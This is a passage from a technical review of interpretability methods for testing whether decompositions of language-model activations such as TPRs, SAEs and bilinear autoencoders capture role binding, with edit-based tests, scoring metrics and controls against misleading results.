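Shifting either the query or the keys redirects attention, and shifting both nearly cancels the effect on attention, just as exchanging both sets of tags restored the answers for Feng and Steinhardt. The effect on the answer cancels less completely, leaving a change of 1.57. Shifting the boxes' keys moves attention as much as the other edits do but doesn't change the answer, so measuring only attention would wrongly suggest that those keys help choose the answer.

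Matching between queries and keys is not clear in the other three models. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the query changed the attention ratio by only 0.26, and it changed the most attended tag less often than a shift in a random direction did (4% against 8%). In two Llama models, shifting the query did little, and shifting both the query and the keys still moved attention by 1.69 and 0.98. The heads in these models seem to rely mostly on tag information in the keys.

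Announcing a swap in the text is therefore a different test from stating the swapped pairing from the start. In these models, the latents at "rabbit" and "sock" should keep their original tags after the swap is announced, so a decomposition that shows them unchanged describes the model correctly. The change should appear at the final colon, where the model computes which tag to look for.

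## Checking whether the decomposition predicts the effect of a swap

An interchange intervention takes its replacement values from a run on another input, so it can succeed even if no one could have predicted those values. In a stricter test, the researcher uses the parts of the decomposition to calculate how the swap should change the activation, applies that change in the original run, and checks whether the model then behaves as it does on the swapped input.

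### Writing the edit

Let $h$ be the activation on the original input and $\hat D$ the swap difference that the decomposition predicts. The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and save $h$ at the chosen layers and tokens.
2. List the parts that the decomposition assigns to the original input and to the swapped one, without running the model on the swapped one.
3. Subtract the first set of parts from $h$ and add the second, which gives $\tilde h = h - \hat D$.
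4. Insert $\tilde h$ and let the model finish.
5. Run the model on the real swapped input and compare the two outputs.

Step 3 changes $h$ only by a difference, so it keeps whatever the decomposition failed to capture. For a TPR, $\hat D$ comes directly from the swap formula. For an SAE, $\hat D$ is the sum of the changes in the latents' values, each multiplied by the latent's direction. The researcher has to get those changes from the labels or from averages over other inputs. Taking them from the real swapped activation would turn the test back into an interchange of latents, which can show that the dictionary is able to express the difference but not that the researcher could have predicted it.

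The edit usually covers several tokens and differs between them. Suppose each token's vector holds that token and everything before it, which is how McCoy and colleagues modelled GPT-OSS. Changing "The spy helped the poet" to "The poet helped the spy" then takes these edits:

| Tokens in the original | Parts to subtract | Parts to add |
|---|---|---|
| The | None | None |
| spy, helped, the | spy as subject | poet as subject |
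| poet, full stop | spy as subject, poet as object | poet as subject, spy as object |

Only the last row involves an exchange. The middle row is a replacement, which a dictionary of marginal latents could produce just as well. To isolate binding, the researcher can take the middle row's activations from the real swapped run and use the decomposition to write only the last row's.

### Scoring the prediction

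Let $L$ be the logit difference on the original input, $L'$ the one on the real swapped input, and $\tilde L$ the one after the edit. The share of the effect that the edit recovers is

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\tilde L - L}{L' - L}$$

A value of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it matched the real swap. A value above 1 means the edit overshot, which is also an error. The denominator can be close to zero on pairs where the swap hardly affects the model, so it is safer to average the numerator and denominator separately over all pairs before dividing.

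The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the edit reverses the model's answer, is easier to explain but cruder. These invented numbers show how the two scores relate, and which baselines they need:

| Run | Logit difference | Answer flips | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, no edit | 4 | No | 0 |
| Real swapped input | −4 | Yes | 1 |
| Full activation from the swapped run | −3 | Yes | 0.875 |
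| Edit written by the decomposition | −1 | Yes | 0.625 |
| Random edit of the same length | 3 | No | 0.125 |

The written edit flips the answer but recovers only 0.625 of the effect. Inserting the full activation from the swapped run recovers 0.875, the most one should expect at this site, so the decomposition achieves about 71% of that maximum. The random edit shows how much of the change could come from disturbing the model.

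A third score is agreement, the share of pairs for which the edited run and the real swapped run give the same answer, right or wrong. It differs from accuracy because a decomposition's approximations can produce more correct answers than the real activations do. McCoy and colleagues trained a small decoder to rebuild complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activation at the full stop. At the middle layer, it got 71% of sentences exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the TPR's approximations of them. An accuracy score would count that improvement as a success, but a decomposition that makes the model more accurate than it is has not predicted its behaviour, so agreement is the better score here.

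### Moving a word to another role

McCoy and colleagues came closest to this test in a large language model. They fitted TPRs to GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They then used the fitted vectors to write edits, a technique that Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2020 as "constituent surgery". To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", the edit is

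$$h \leftarrow h - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}})$$

Apart from $h$, everything on the right-hand side comes from the fitted equation, so the edit needs no second run of the model. McCoy and colleagues applied such edits to every affected token in all 25 layers. They tried 31 types of edit on 100 examples each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. These are the edits they describe that rearrange the input without changing its content:

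| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 0.950 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

McCoy and colleagues take the gap between 0.903 and 1 as a sign that the network follows a symbolic structure only approximately. Some of the gap may have simpler causes, such as an imperfect fit or the model's mistakes. On unedited inputs, GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passivization problems.

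Most of these edits move something into an empty slot, which is an easier test than exchanging two things. Suppose a decomposition had latents for "clever is mentioned", "the subject has an adjective" and "the object has an adjective". With one adjective in the sentence, those latents describe the move completely, although none of them links "clever" to anyone. Using two adjectives would rule this out, because both slots stay full and only the pairing changes between "the clever doctor helped the polite lawyer" and "the polite doctor helped the clever lawyer". The only edit of this kind in the table is the number swap, such as exchanging 7 and 3 in $7 + (-6) \times 3$, which changes the answer from −11 to −39.

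The researchers also repeated the edits on the moved or replaced token alone. For replacements, this worked almost as well as editing every affected token, but for changes of role it worked substantially worse. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word but spread its role over the tokens that follow. A decomposition fitted at a single token could describe that token correctly and still fail to predict the effect of a role swap.

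#### Roles or word order

An edit labelled "subject adjective to object adjective" might work only because it moves a word a few places to the right. To check, McCoy and colleagues found pairs of moves that are the same in word order but differ in structure. In one pair, both moves shift "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian", which takes it from fifth to eighth place. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the adjective moves from the phrase that describes the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves from the object to the phrase that describes the object.

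They then applied each edit to the other sentence. If only word order mattered, the edits would be interchangeable. Over eight conditions, the edit written for the sentence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The other edit succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 cases, but 38% to 61% of the time in the other four, all involving relative clauses. So the edits mostly depend on sentence structure, but in sentences with relative clauses they also depend partly on what the two moves share, probably including word order. A role-swap test can likewise apply an edit written for an active sentence to a passive one, where it should fail unless the roles match.

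### Writing swaps for unseen pairs

The edits so far use role-filler pairs that may have been in the data used to fit the TPR, so a memorised list of pairs could produce them too. To check whether the TPR has learned a rule, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fit and then tested the TPR on inputs that contain them.

The baseline for these results is the best a method could do without any rule. Such a method could identify which words are present and place the familiar pairs correctly, leaving $n$ unfamiliar words for $n$ empty slots. Guessing their arrangement succeeds with probability $1/n!$. With one unseen pair, the baseline is 1 because the last word has to go in the last slot, so these inputs can't show whether a method has a rule. A swap that creates two unseen pairs has a baseline of ½.

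In validation tests with two unseen pairs, the TPRs fitted to GPT-OSS scored 0.94 on syllogisms and 1.00 on the program and sentence tasks. On arithmetic they scored 0.43, below the baseline, and arithmetic was also the only task in which the TPR did not generalise on the final test. The number swap reached 0.978 on arithmetic, so the clearest exchange in the study comes from the task with the weakest evidence that the vectors factor into numbers and positions. With only 19 possible numbers and three positions, the network or the fit could use a list of pairings instead.

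A TPR with enough dimensions can give each pair an arbitrary vector instead of finding a rule, so McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the filler and role vectors to leave dimensions unused. For TPRs fitted to full-stop activations in three language models, the penalty raised scores on validation inputs with five unseen pairs from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. The baseline was 1/120.

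A control on artificial encoders supports reading this as evidence of a rule. One encoder was an explicit TPR, and the other gave each role-filler pair its own random vector. The method approximated both well on familiar pairs but generalised to unseen pairs only for the TPR. Anyone who reports that a decomposition produces correct swaps should therefore say whether the pairs were new.

In these tests, the TPR replaced whole representations rather than editing them. A stricter swap test would leave "doctor as object" and "lawyer as subject" out of the fit, then use the fit to write the swap that produces those two pairs.

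### SAEs and patches built from a TPR

The SAEs that Zhang and McCoy construct from a fitted TPR have known labels from the start, so they could write a swap.

The latent for filler $f_\star$ in role $j$ has the encoder row

$$w = (W^{+})^\top (u_j \otimes f_\star)$$

where $W^{+}$ approximately undoes $W$ and $u_j$ is the unbinding vector for the role. After subtracting the offset, this computes the dot product of $f_\star$ with whatever filler currently has role $j$. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder matrix, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.

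Because of the dot product, a latent is rarely simply on or off. Let "doctor" be $(1, 0)$ and "lawyer" be $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap because both are occupations. When the doctor is the subject, "doctor as subject" has the value 1 and "lawyer as subject" has the value 0.6. The swap exchanges these values, so the correct edit lowers the first latent by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.4. Setting "doctor as subject" to 0 because of its label would overshoot. To write an edit, a researcher needs to know both the SAE's labels and the values the latents take when other fillers have the role.

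The constructed SAEs scored 99.53% to 99.98% on Zhang and McCoy's latent quality measure in four of the six models, 99.32% in OLMo2, and 94.92% in Qwen3-8B. Latents that ignore roles can average 99.37% on these sentences, so only the scores in the first four models are clearly above what presence alone explains.

#### Patches without a second run

The same paper also tests edits on the models' behaviour. The destination prompt is "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model should answer "actor". The source prompt is the same except that "linguist" replaces "actor". Ordinary activation patching is an interchange intervention at one layer and token. Zhang and McCoy instead computed the difference between the two activations from a TPR fitted to each layer:

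$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

They compared the two kinds of patch at every layer and at 14 token positions:

| Model | Correlation between the two sets of effects | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The agreement is very close, although both figures probably benefit from the many positions where neither patch has any effect. It also shows that explained variance is a poor guide to behaviour, since Zhang and McCoy's separate TPR fits to the final-layer activation at the full stop explained only 64% to 74% of the variance in these three models.

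The edit replaces one subject with another, and a plain sum with one direction per occupation also predicts a fixed difference, $e(\text{linguist}) - e(\text{actor})$. The near-perfect correlation is therefore about equally consistent with a TPR, a list of pairings and a bag of words. It does confirm that the model's response to a replacement is predictable, which the swap test requires.

A true swap would compare "the actor will see the student" with "the student will see the actor". Once the model has read both nouns, the plain sum no longer predicts a difference between the two sentences, but the TPR and the list of pairings still do.

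The experiment would need a different second sentence, because "the student will be seen by the" names the original object and so contradicts the swapped text. A neutral continuation, such as "The one who will see the other is the", would suit both the original and the swapped text. The researcher would also have to patch both nouns together in the early layers, since patching only one would create the text "the student will see the student", or patch the final token in the later layers. Zhang and McCoy found that the position that matters shifts from the subject to the final token.

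Their test of unseen pairs leaves a similar gap, because explained variance can stay high while binding goes wrong. They withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role, and the TPRs still explained 95% of the variance on sentences containing the withheld noun-role pairs, compared with 97% on ordinary test sentences. Their number-sequence networks provide a behavioural check. When the TPR replaced the encoder's output on sequences with unseen pairs, the decoder still gave the right answer 94% of the time on average, ranging from 82% to 100% across the six networks.

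### Editing names and positions with SAE latents

An earlier version of the test, which Makelov and colleagues ran on GPT-2, asks whether SAE latents can do what a labelled dictionary can. They describe each prompt, such as the one in which John gives Mary a book, by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first. Each value of each attribute gets a vector, for example

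$$u_{\text{recipient = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation of an attention head. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such vectors, and changing the recipient to John means adding $u_{\text{recipient = John}} - u_{\text{recipient = Mary}}$. This labelled dictionary serves as the standard for the SAEs.

Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next word as it does when given the full activation from the prompt the edit is meant to imitate. It is the agreement score with that activation as the reference.

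SAE latents come without such labels, so Makelov and colleagues searched for at most $k$ latents to remove or add. In the first version, they chose the latents that brought the activation closest to the real one from the other prompt. In the second, they picked latents by how well they detect the relevant attribute value. With $k = 2$, which matches the labelled dictionary's edit, standard SAEs did much worse than the labelled dictionary. Gated and top-k SAEs, two newer designs, came close to it, especially in the first version. Larger values of $k$ helped standard SAEs only a little. SAEs trained on general text rather than on these prompts did even worse, and an SAE whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values did significantly worse than a normally trained one.

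The paper also guards against a trick that any written edit could exploit. An SAE with one latent for every combination of recipient, giver and order would need about 100,000 latents, but it could then make any edit by switching one latent off and another on. This would overwrite everything the activation says about the prompt. To detect it, Makelov and colleagues gave each latent a weight,

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{f_i d_i \cdot (\hat x - b)}{\lVert \hat x - b \rVert^2}$$

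where $b$ is the SAE's offset. The weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the removed latents is the share of the reconstruction that the edit discards. A good role-swap edit should have a small one at a site where binding accounts for little of the activation.

The method also worked on a second GPT-2 task, completing the end year of an event so that it comes after the start year. Exchanging two latents per attention head reproduced the effect of the real activation in 90% of cases. The outputs already matched in 38% of cases without any edit, so agreement needs a no-edit baseline. On a third task, in a small model trained on children's stories, exchanging up to eight latents did not match the labelled dictionary.

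None of these edits is a role swap. Changing the recipient's name brings in a new name, and changing which name comes first leaves giver and recipient as they were. The labelled dictionary could write the missing edit, since it has separate vectors for Mary as recipient and Mary as giver:

$$a \leftarrow a + (u_{\text{recipient = John}} - u_{\text{recipient = Mary}}) + (u_{\text{giver = Mary}} - u_{\text{giver = John}})$$

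The SAE search would also have to change. Both versions take the latents to add, and their values, from the real activation of the other prompt, so a pass means that two latents can carry the change. A prediction would require fixing the latents and their values beforehand on different prompts.

The results depended heavily on the choice of attributes. Makelov and colleagues tried a richer dictionary with a separate vector for each name in each order, such as "Mary is the recipient and comes first". It came out much like the simpler one, with each vector close to a name part plus half of an order part, so at these sites a name and the order hardly interact. A dictionary that recorded the first, second and third names in the prompt did badly, probably because the task depends on which earlier name the third one repeats, and a sum of three separate vectors can't represent a match between two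 of them. A decomposition that lists the name in each position may therefore look complete to a reader but leave out the relation the model uses.

Later work has adopted parts of this design. McCoy and colleagues, and Zhang and McCoy, construct their edits without using the other prompt's activation, which removes the main weakness of the SAE search. A role swap on the original prompts could now use Munigety's latents for recipients and givers.

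### Decompositions with interaction terms

Some decompositions try to represent combinations of features directly. Whether this helps with a swap depends on what they combine. PolySAE, for instance, adds products of latents to the decoder, and a decoder of this kind has the form

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j d_{ij}$$

If every latent is marginal and keeps its value under the swap, every product of latents also keeps its value. In a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the latents for red, blue, square and circle are all active, so the product of the red and circle latents is as large as the product of the red and square latents, both before and after the swap.

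Products become useful once the latents mark slots. In the four texts about Alice and Bob, "Alice comes first" has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and "France comes first" has 1, 1, 0, 0, so their product is 1, 0, 0, 0. The product of "Bob comes first" and "Thailand comes first" is 0, 0, 0, 1. If the decoder gives both products the same direction, they sum to 1, 0, 0, 1, which is the pattern of "Alice lives in France", even though no latent represents that pairing. Such a decomposition could produce the edit for a swap by changing the slot latents and recomputing the products.

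The same constraint applies to Claflin's joint training, which fits feature identity (which features are present) together with feature integration (how they combine). In a swap pair, the identity part should stay the same and the integration part should account for the whole change, which is possible only if at least one of the integration part's inputs differs between the two texts. A direct test would be to transfer only the integration part of the predicted edit and see whether the answer flips.

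Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder instead. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the SAE's weighted sum with a weighted sum of products of activation values:

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x$$

Here $W_i$ is a table of weights, one for each pair of positions in the activation vector $x$. Diagonal entries weight the squares of single values, and off-diagonal entries weight products of two different values. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all such products, $xx^\top$, rather than $x$ itself. In its simplest form, a latent squares the projection onto one direction, $(w_i \cdot x)^2$. The sum of two such squares detects two directions occurring together, and the first square minus the second detects the first direction without the second.

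Bilinear latents suit co-location because a single latent can multiply the projection onto "square" by the projection onto "the previous word is red". The latent is then active on a red square and inactive on a blue one, as a conjunctive latent should be.

Squaring also discards signs, and the vectors $x$ and $-x$ give the same table of products. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when opposite directions encode the same concept, but binding can depend on the sign. Suppose the two pairings differ only in one coordinate, which is +0.2 for one and −0.2 for the other. A latent that squares this coordinate gives 0.04 for both pairings and does not distinguish them, while a latent that multiplies it by a coordinate with the constant value 1 gives +0.2 and −0.2. A bilinear autoencoder can therefore pass or fail the test depending on whether training has produced latents that multiply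 the binding coordinate by a stable one.

Editing the latents changes the reconstructed table, which must then be converted back into an activation vector before the model can use it. One option is to take the table's leading eigenvector, scale it by the square root of its eigenvalue, and choose the sign that puts it closer to the original activation. The result is exact only if the edited table is still the outer product of a vector with itself.

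Dooms and colleagues report that latents built from several squares lower the reconstruction error on language models, and that autoencoders with different constraints find the same subspaces even though their dictionaries differ. These findings concern the shape of the activations. Testing whether the latents capture binding would require the same comparison used for the other decompositions, which scores the written edit against the real swap.

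## Results that mislead and the controls that expose them

Editing a component can reverse the model's answers even if the model doesn't use that component for binding. An edit can also leave the answers unchanged when the component does carry binding. Some of these misleading results come from confounds in the inputs, which the four-text design removes. The others come from how researchers choose the edit, fit the decomposition or add up its effects.

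### The edit works, but exchanging the whole activation does not

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when the doctor is the helper and −1 when the lawyer is, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every input, but later layers would add four times its value to the logit difference for "doctor" over "lawyer" if it did change. The model gets its answer from elsewhere, and its logit difference is 3.

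The original activation is $h = (1, 0)$ and the swapped one is $h_s = (-1, 0)$. Exchanging the whole activation has no effect, because only the unread coordinate changes. Now exchange only the part along the direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h_s - h)\big) = (1,0) + (-1,-1) = (0,-1)$$

The logit difference falls from 3 to −1, which reverses the answer. The edit has turned a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second coordinate, which the real swap never changes.

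*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and describes the first coordinate as causally disconnected and the second as dormant. The risk is greatest when a researcher finds the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that exchanging it produces the desired answer. MLP layers have many disconnected directions that this training can use. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix maps each MLP layer's 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the layer's output.

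They trained DAS directions on the John and Mary prompts to find where GPT-2 represents which name came first. This is order rather than role, but the same test applies to both. One direction was in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the exchange. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the average logit difference changed sign.

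| What was exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction keeps about nine-tenths of its effect without the disconnected part, but the MLP direction keeps less than a third.

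Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that this test can reject a correct direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that stores its input $x$ as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit the true carrier of the signal and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ an illusory direction. If the input is 1 and the source input is 5, exchanging along either direction gives the output 5. Removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and exchanging along that gives only 1.8, so the correct direction keeps just 20% of its effect.

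That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues expect the result to get worse when this vector is rescaled to length one, but the rescaled vector restores the full output of 5. The illusory direction does at least as well, keeping 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The test therefore can't favour the correct direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden units swaps them.

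Wu and colleagues also see the 4.2% reversal rate as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 solves the task more than 90% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the same signal, so three components with effects of this size could reverse the answer together. For a role-swap test, the whole-MLP result matters more than either argument, because exchanging everything in that MLP doesn't move the model towards the other answer. The MLP therefore passes on no such signal on these inputs.

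Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general control. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part can therefore exceed that of the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, exchanging along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the logit difference by 4, which cancels the fall of 4 along $d$.

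Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS directions with whole-activation exchanges at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, exchanging the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, even when another region of the same layer was exchanged with it. The direction's effect there was usually small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. The excess came mostly from the training objective, which rewards larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the whole-activation effect, the directions' effects stayed close to it.

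When an edit recovers more of a role swap than the full swapped activation does, the excess neither makes the edit better evidence nor proves that its direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in the table exceeds the whole activation, and Makelov and colleagues found good evidence that GPT-2 uses it. If the full activation has no effect at a site, alone or with another region, the researcher shouldn't claim that the model uses binding from that site. Rerunning the edit with the original attention weights then shows whether it worked by redirecting attention. At the 4,300 sites, restoring those weights removed 75% of the total effect.

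The edited activation $(0,-1)$ also never occurs on a natural input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that DAS, SAE reconstruction, and average-difference edits like those Feng and Steinhardt used on binding IDs all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. They do not conclude that the binding-ID results are wrong. Such differences are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they can also activate hidden pathways or change behaviour that the test question doesn't reveal. A researcher should therefore measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones and ask the edited model some unrelated questions.

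### A flexible map fits every hypothesis

A researcher can learn a function instead of a direction. The function translates activations into variables such as "who is the helper", and the researcher edits a variable and translates the result back into an activation. If the model's answers always follow the edit, the model seems to contain the variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this function an alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, if its complexity is not limited, an alignment map exists between essentially any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. Their main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that produces it. The map can then act as a lookup table that sends each edited state to an activation producing the required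 answer. A perfect score in that case reflects the map's capacity and is not evidence of how the network computes.

On the John-and-Mary task, in language models with random weights, trained nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy, the share of edits that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

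Linear maps seem preferable, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. A linear map can miss a code that multiplies fillers and roles, so a researcher studying binding can't simply rule out nonlinear maps.

Testing on new names is a useful control. When the training and test sets shared no names, the learned map failed on the test set. In a role-swap test, researchers can fit the map on some names, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the map does equally well on the random copy, its score is not evidence of binding. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) takes similar precautions with a linear map. It reports only the margin over random subspaces and a simpler edit, and checks whether the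 learned subspace works on other types of problem.

### The reconstruction error carries the binding

An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error, giving $h = \hat h + \varepsilon$ on the original text and $h' = \hat h' + \varepsilon'$ on the swapped one. If a researcher inserts $\hat h' + \varepsilon'$ into the original run and the answer reverses, this isn't evidence that the latents capture binding, because the sum is exactly $h'$. The answer would reverse even if every latent had the same value in both texts. High explained variance doesn't rule out this possibility.

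The control is to exchange the reconstruction and the error separately. These invented logit differences show what to expect:

| Reconstruction from | Error from | If the latents carry binding | If the error carries binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Original text | 4 | 4 |
| Swapped text | Original text | −3 | 3 |
| Original text | Swapped text | 3 | −3 |
| Swapped text | Swapped text | −4 | −4 |

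If neither exchange alone reverses the answer, both parts probably carry some of the binding, and the size of the change from each exchange indicates how much that part contributes.

The middle rows combine halves of two different activations, and the combination alone could disturb the model. The fourth of the Alice-and-Bob texts again provides a baseline, because substituting its error for the original one doesn't change who lives where. If this substitution moves the answer as much as the swapped text's error does, the effect doesn't come from binding.

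### The edit changes nothing

An exchange sometimes has no effect because the model spreads the information over several components or keeps copies of it. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order on the output of each attention head in layer 8. No single head gave an interchange accuracy above zero, but the combined output of the layer's attention gave about 48%. Together, two heads that earlier work had linked to this signal reached less than 20%. A researcher who exchanged heads one at a time would have concluded that the layer doesn't matter.

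Copies can also sit in the residual stream. Oh and Demberg initially identified heads in Gemma 2 that write each box's identity where the box is mentioned, but none of these heads were among the 38 left in their box-swapping circuit after pruning. They suggest that the residual stream already held this information. Other components may be backups that are normally inactive and contribute only when an edit disrupts the usual pathway.

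A component can contribute to binding even if exchanging it alone does nothing. To detect such components, the researcher can start from an exchange that must work. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that exchanging every token's residual-stream activation at one layer reproduces the other text's output exactly, as long as the two texts have the same length and aligned positions. If it doesn't, the code has a bug or the texts don't meet those conditions. The researcher can then restore one component at a time to its original value. If restoring a component brings the original answer back, that component contributes to binding.

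A test can also fail because the activation encodes the binding in a way that averages can't detect. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for which name comes first and another for which country comes first. On the two texts that place Alice in France, the activations are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. On the other two, they are $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both pairs average to $(0,0)$, so the averages don't distinguish the two bindings. But the product of the coordinates is +1 when Alice lives in France and −1 when she doesn't, and a later layer could compute it. A quadratic probe would find the pairing. But the probe may be doing the multiplication itself, so the researcher still has to exchange the activation and check the model's answer.

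A direction can also fail on a new topic because the model uses a different subspace there. When Arora and colleagues moved interaction components between topics in their date-calculation prompts, the three-way component transferred inconsistently. After they fitted an alignment between the two subspaces on 70% of the samples, transfer improved on the rest, especially for the three-way component.

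### No latent follows the swap

If no latent has the pattern of "Alice lives in France", the SAE may have lost the binding or spread it over several latents. The result may also depend on which SAE the researcher trained. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) studied this in two vision encoders by training five SAEs from different random starting points in each of three settings. The study paired latents across SAEs by how closely their dictionary directions agreed, removed each latent and its partner in separate runs, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first latent.

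Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none did when the second SAE had random directions. Two latents can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. Comparing what they add to each token predicted the outcome better, and was wrong on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images.

These results come from images rather than sentences, but they suggest that a role-swap result from one SAE may not hold for another. A researcher should repeat the comparison on SAEs trained from several starting points, and match latents by their values and effects as well as their directions. Where one SAE has a single latent for a pairing, another may need several. For this case, Li's method adds latents one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brings the sum closest to the original latent's contribution.

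In addition to their adjective experiments, Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 70 known directions. When the SAE was wide enough, the latents active for two features presented together were close to the union of those active for each feature alone. The changes in active latents that they saw in language models therefore don't follow from the SAE design alone.

The dictionary may also fail specifically on new combinations of concepts, which role swaps often create. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), using synthetic data with known concepts. In the basic design, the training data pairs the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs did not reliably recover the concepts in unseen combinations.

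To find out why, they replaced the SAE's encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions for each input. This didn't close the gap when the procedure used the SAE's own dictionary, but recovery was nearly perfect at every size they tested when it used the true directions. The problem was the learned dictionary, in which many directions were substantially wrong.

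A researcher can compare any SAE's encoder with a per-input search over its dictionary. If the search finds latents that follow the swap, the encoder caused the SAE to fail the test. If it doesn't, the dictionary probably lacks the right directions. Real models have no known true dictionary, but for simple sentences, the SAEs that Zhang and McCoy built from a fitted TPR could serve as a substitute.

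Barin-Pacela and colleagues also warn that a linear probe may not detect everything an activation contains. They estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with linear ones. A typical language model's activations have a few thousand dimensions, so a concept can be represented as a direction and still be hard to recover with a linear probe.

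### The latents change correctly, but their effects do not add up

If the latents follow the swap but the sum of their individual effects doesn't match the change in the model's answer, the dictionary may be poor, or the later layers may combine the latents in ways that a sum leaves out.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how much such combinations matter. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents, remove random subsets of them, and record the model's response, such as the score of an answer. Everything else in the activation, including the reconstruction error, stays fixed. They then fit the best prediction that gives each latent one fixed effect and adds these up. The first-order residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that this prediction misses:

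$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{variance left unexplained by single-latent effects}}{\text{total variance of the response}}$$

A second version also gives every pair of latents its own effect. Ma and colleagues fitted both versions on 256 subsets per prompt and tested them on 128 other subsets.

The residual was above zero in all 57 settings tested, though often small. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour compared, the SAE's latents had a lower residual than random mixtures of the same 16 contributions, which cover the same subspace and have the same total. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures. Adding pair effects improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 cases, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996. In a harder experiment that steered a model with combinations of latents on difficult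 multiple-choice questions, it rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

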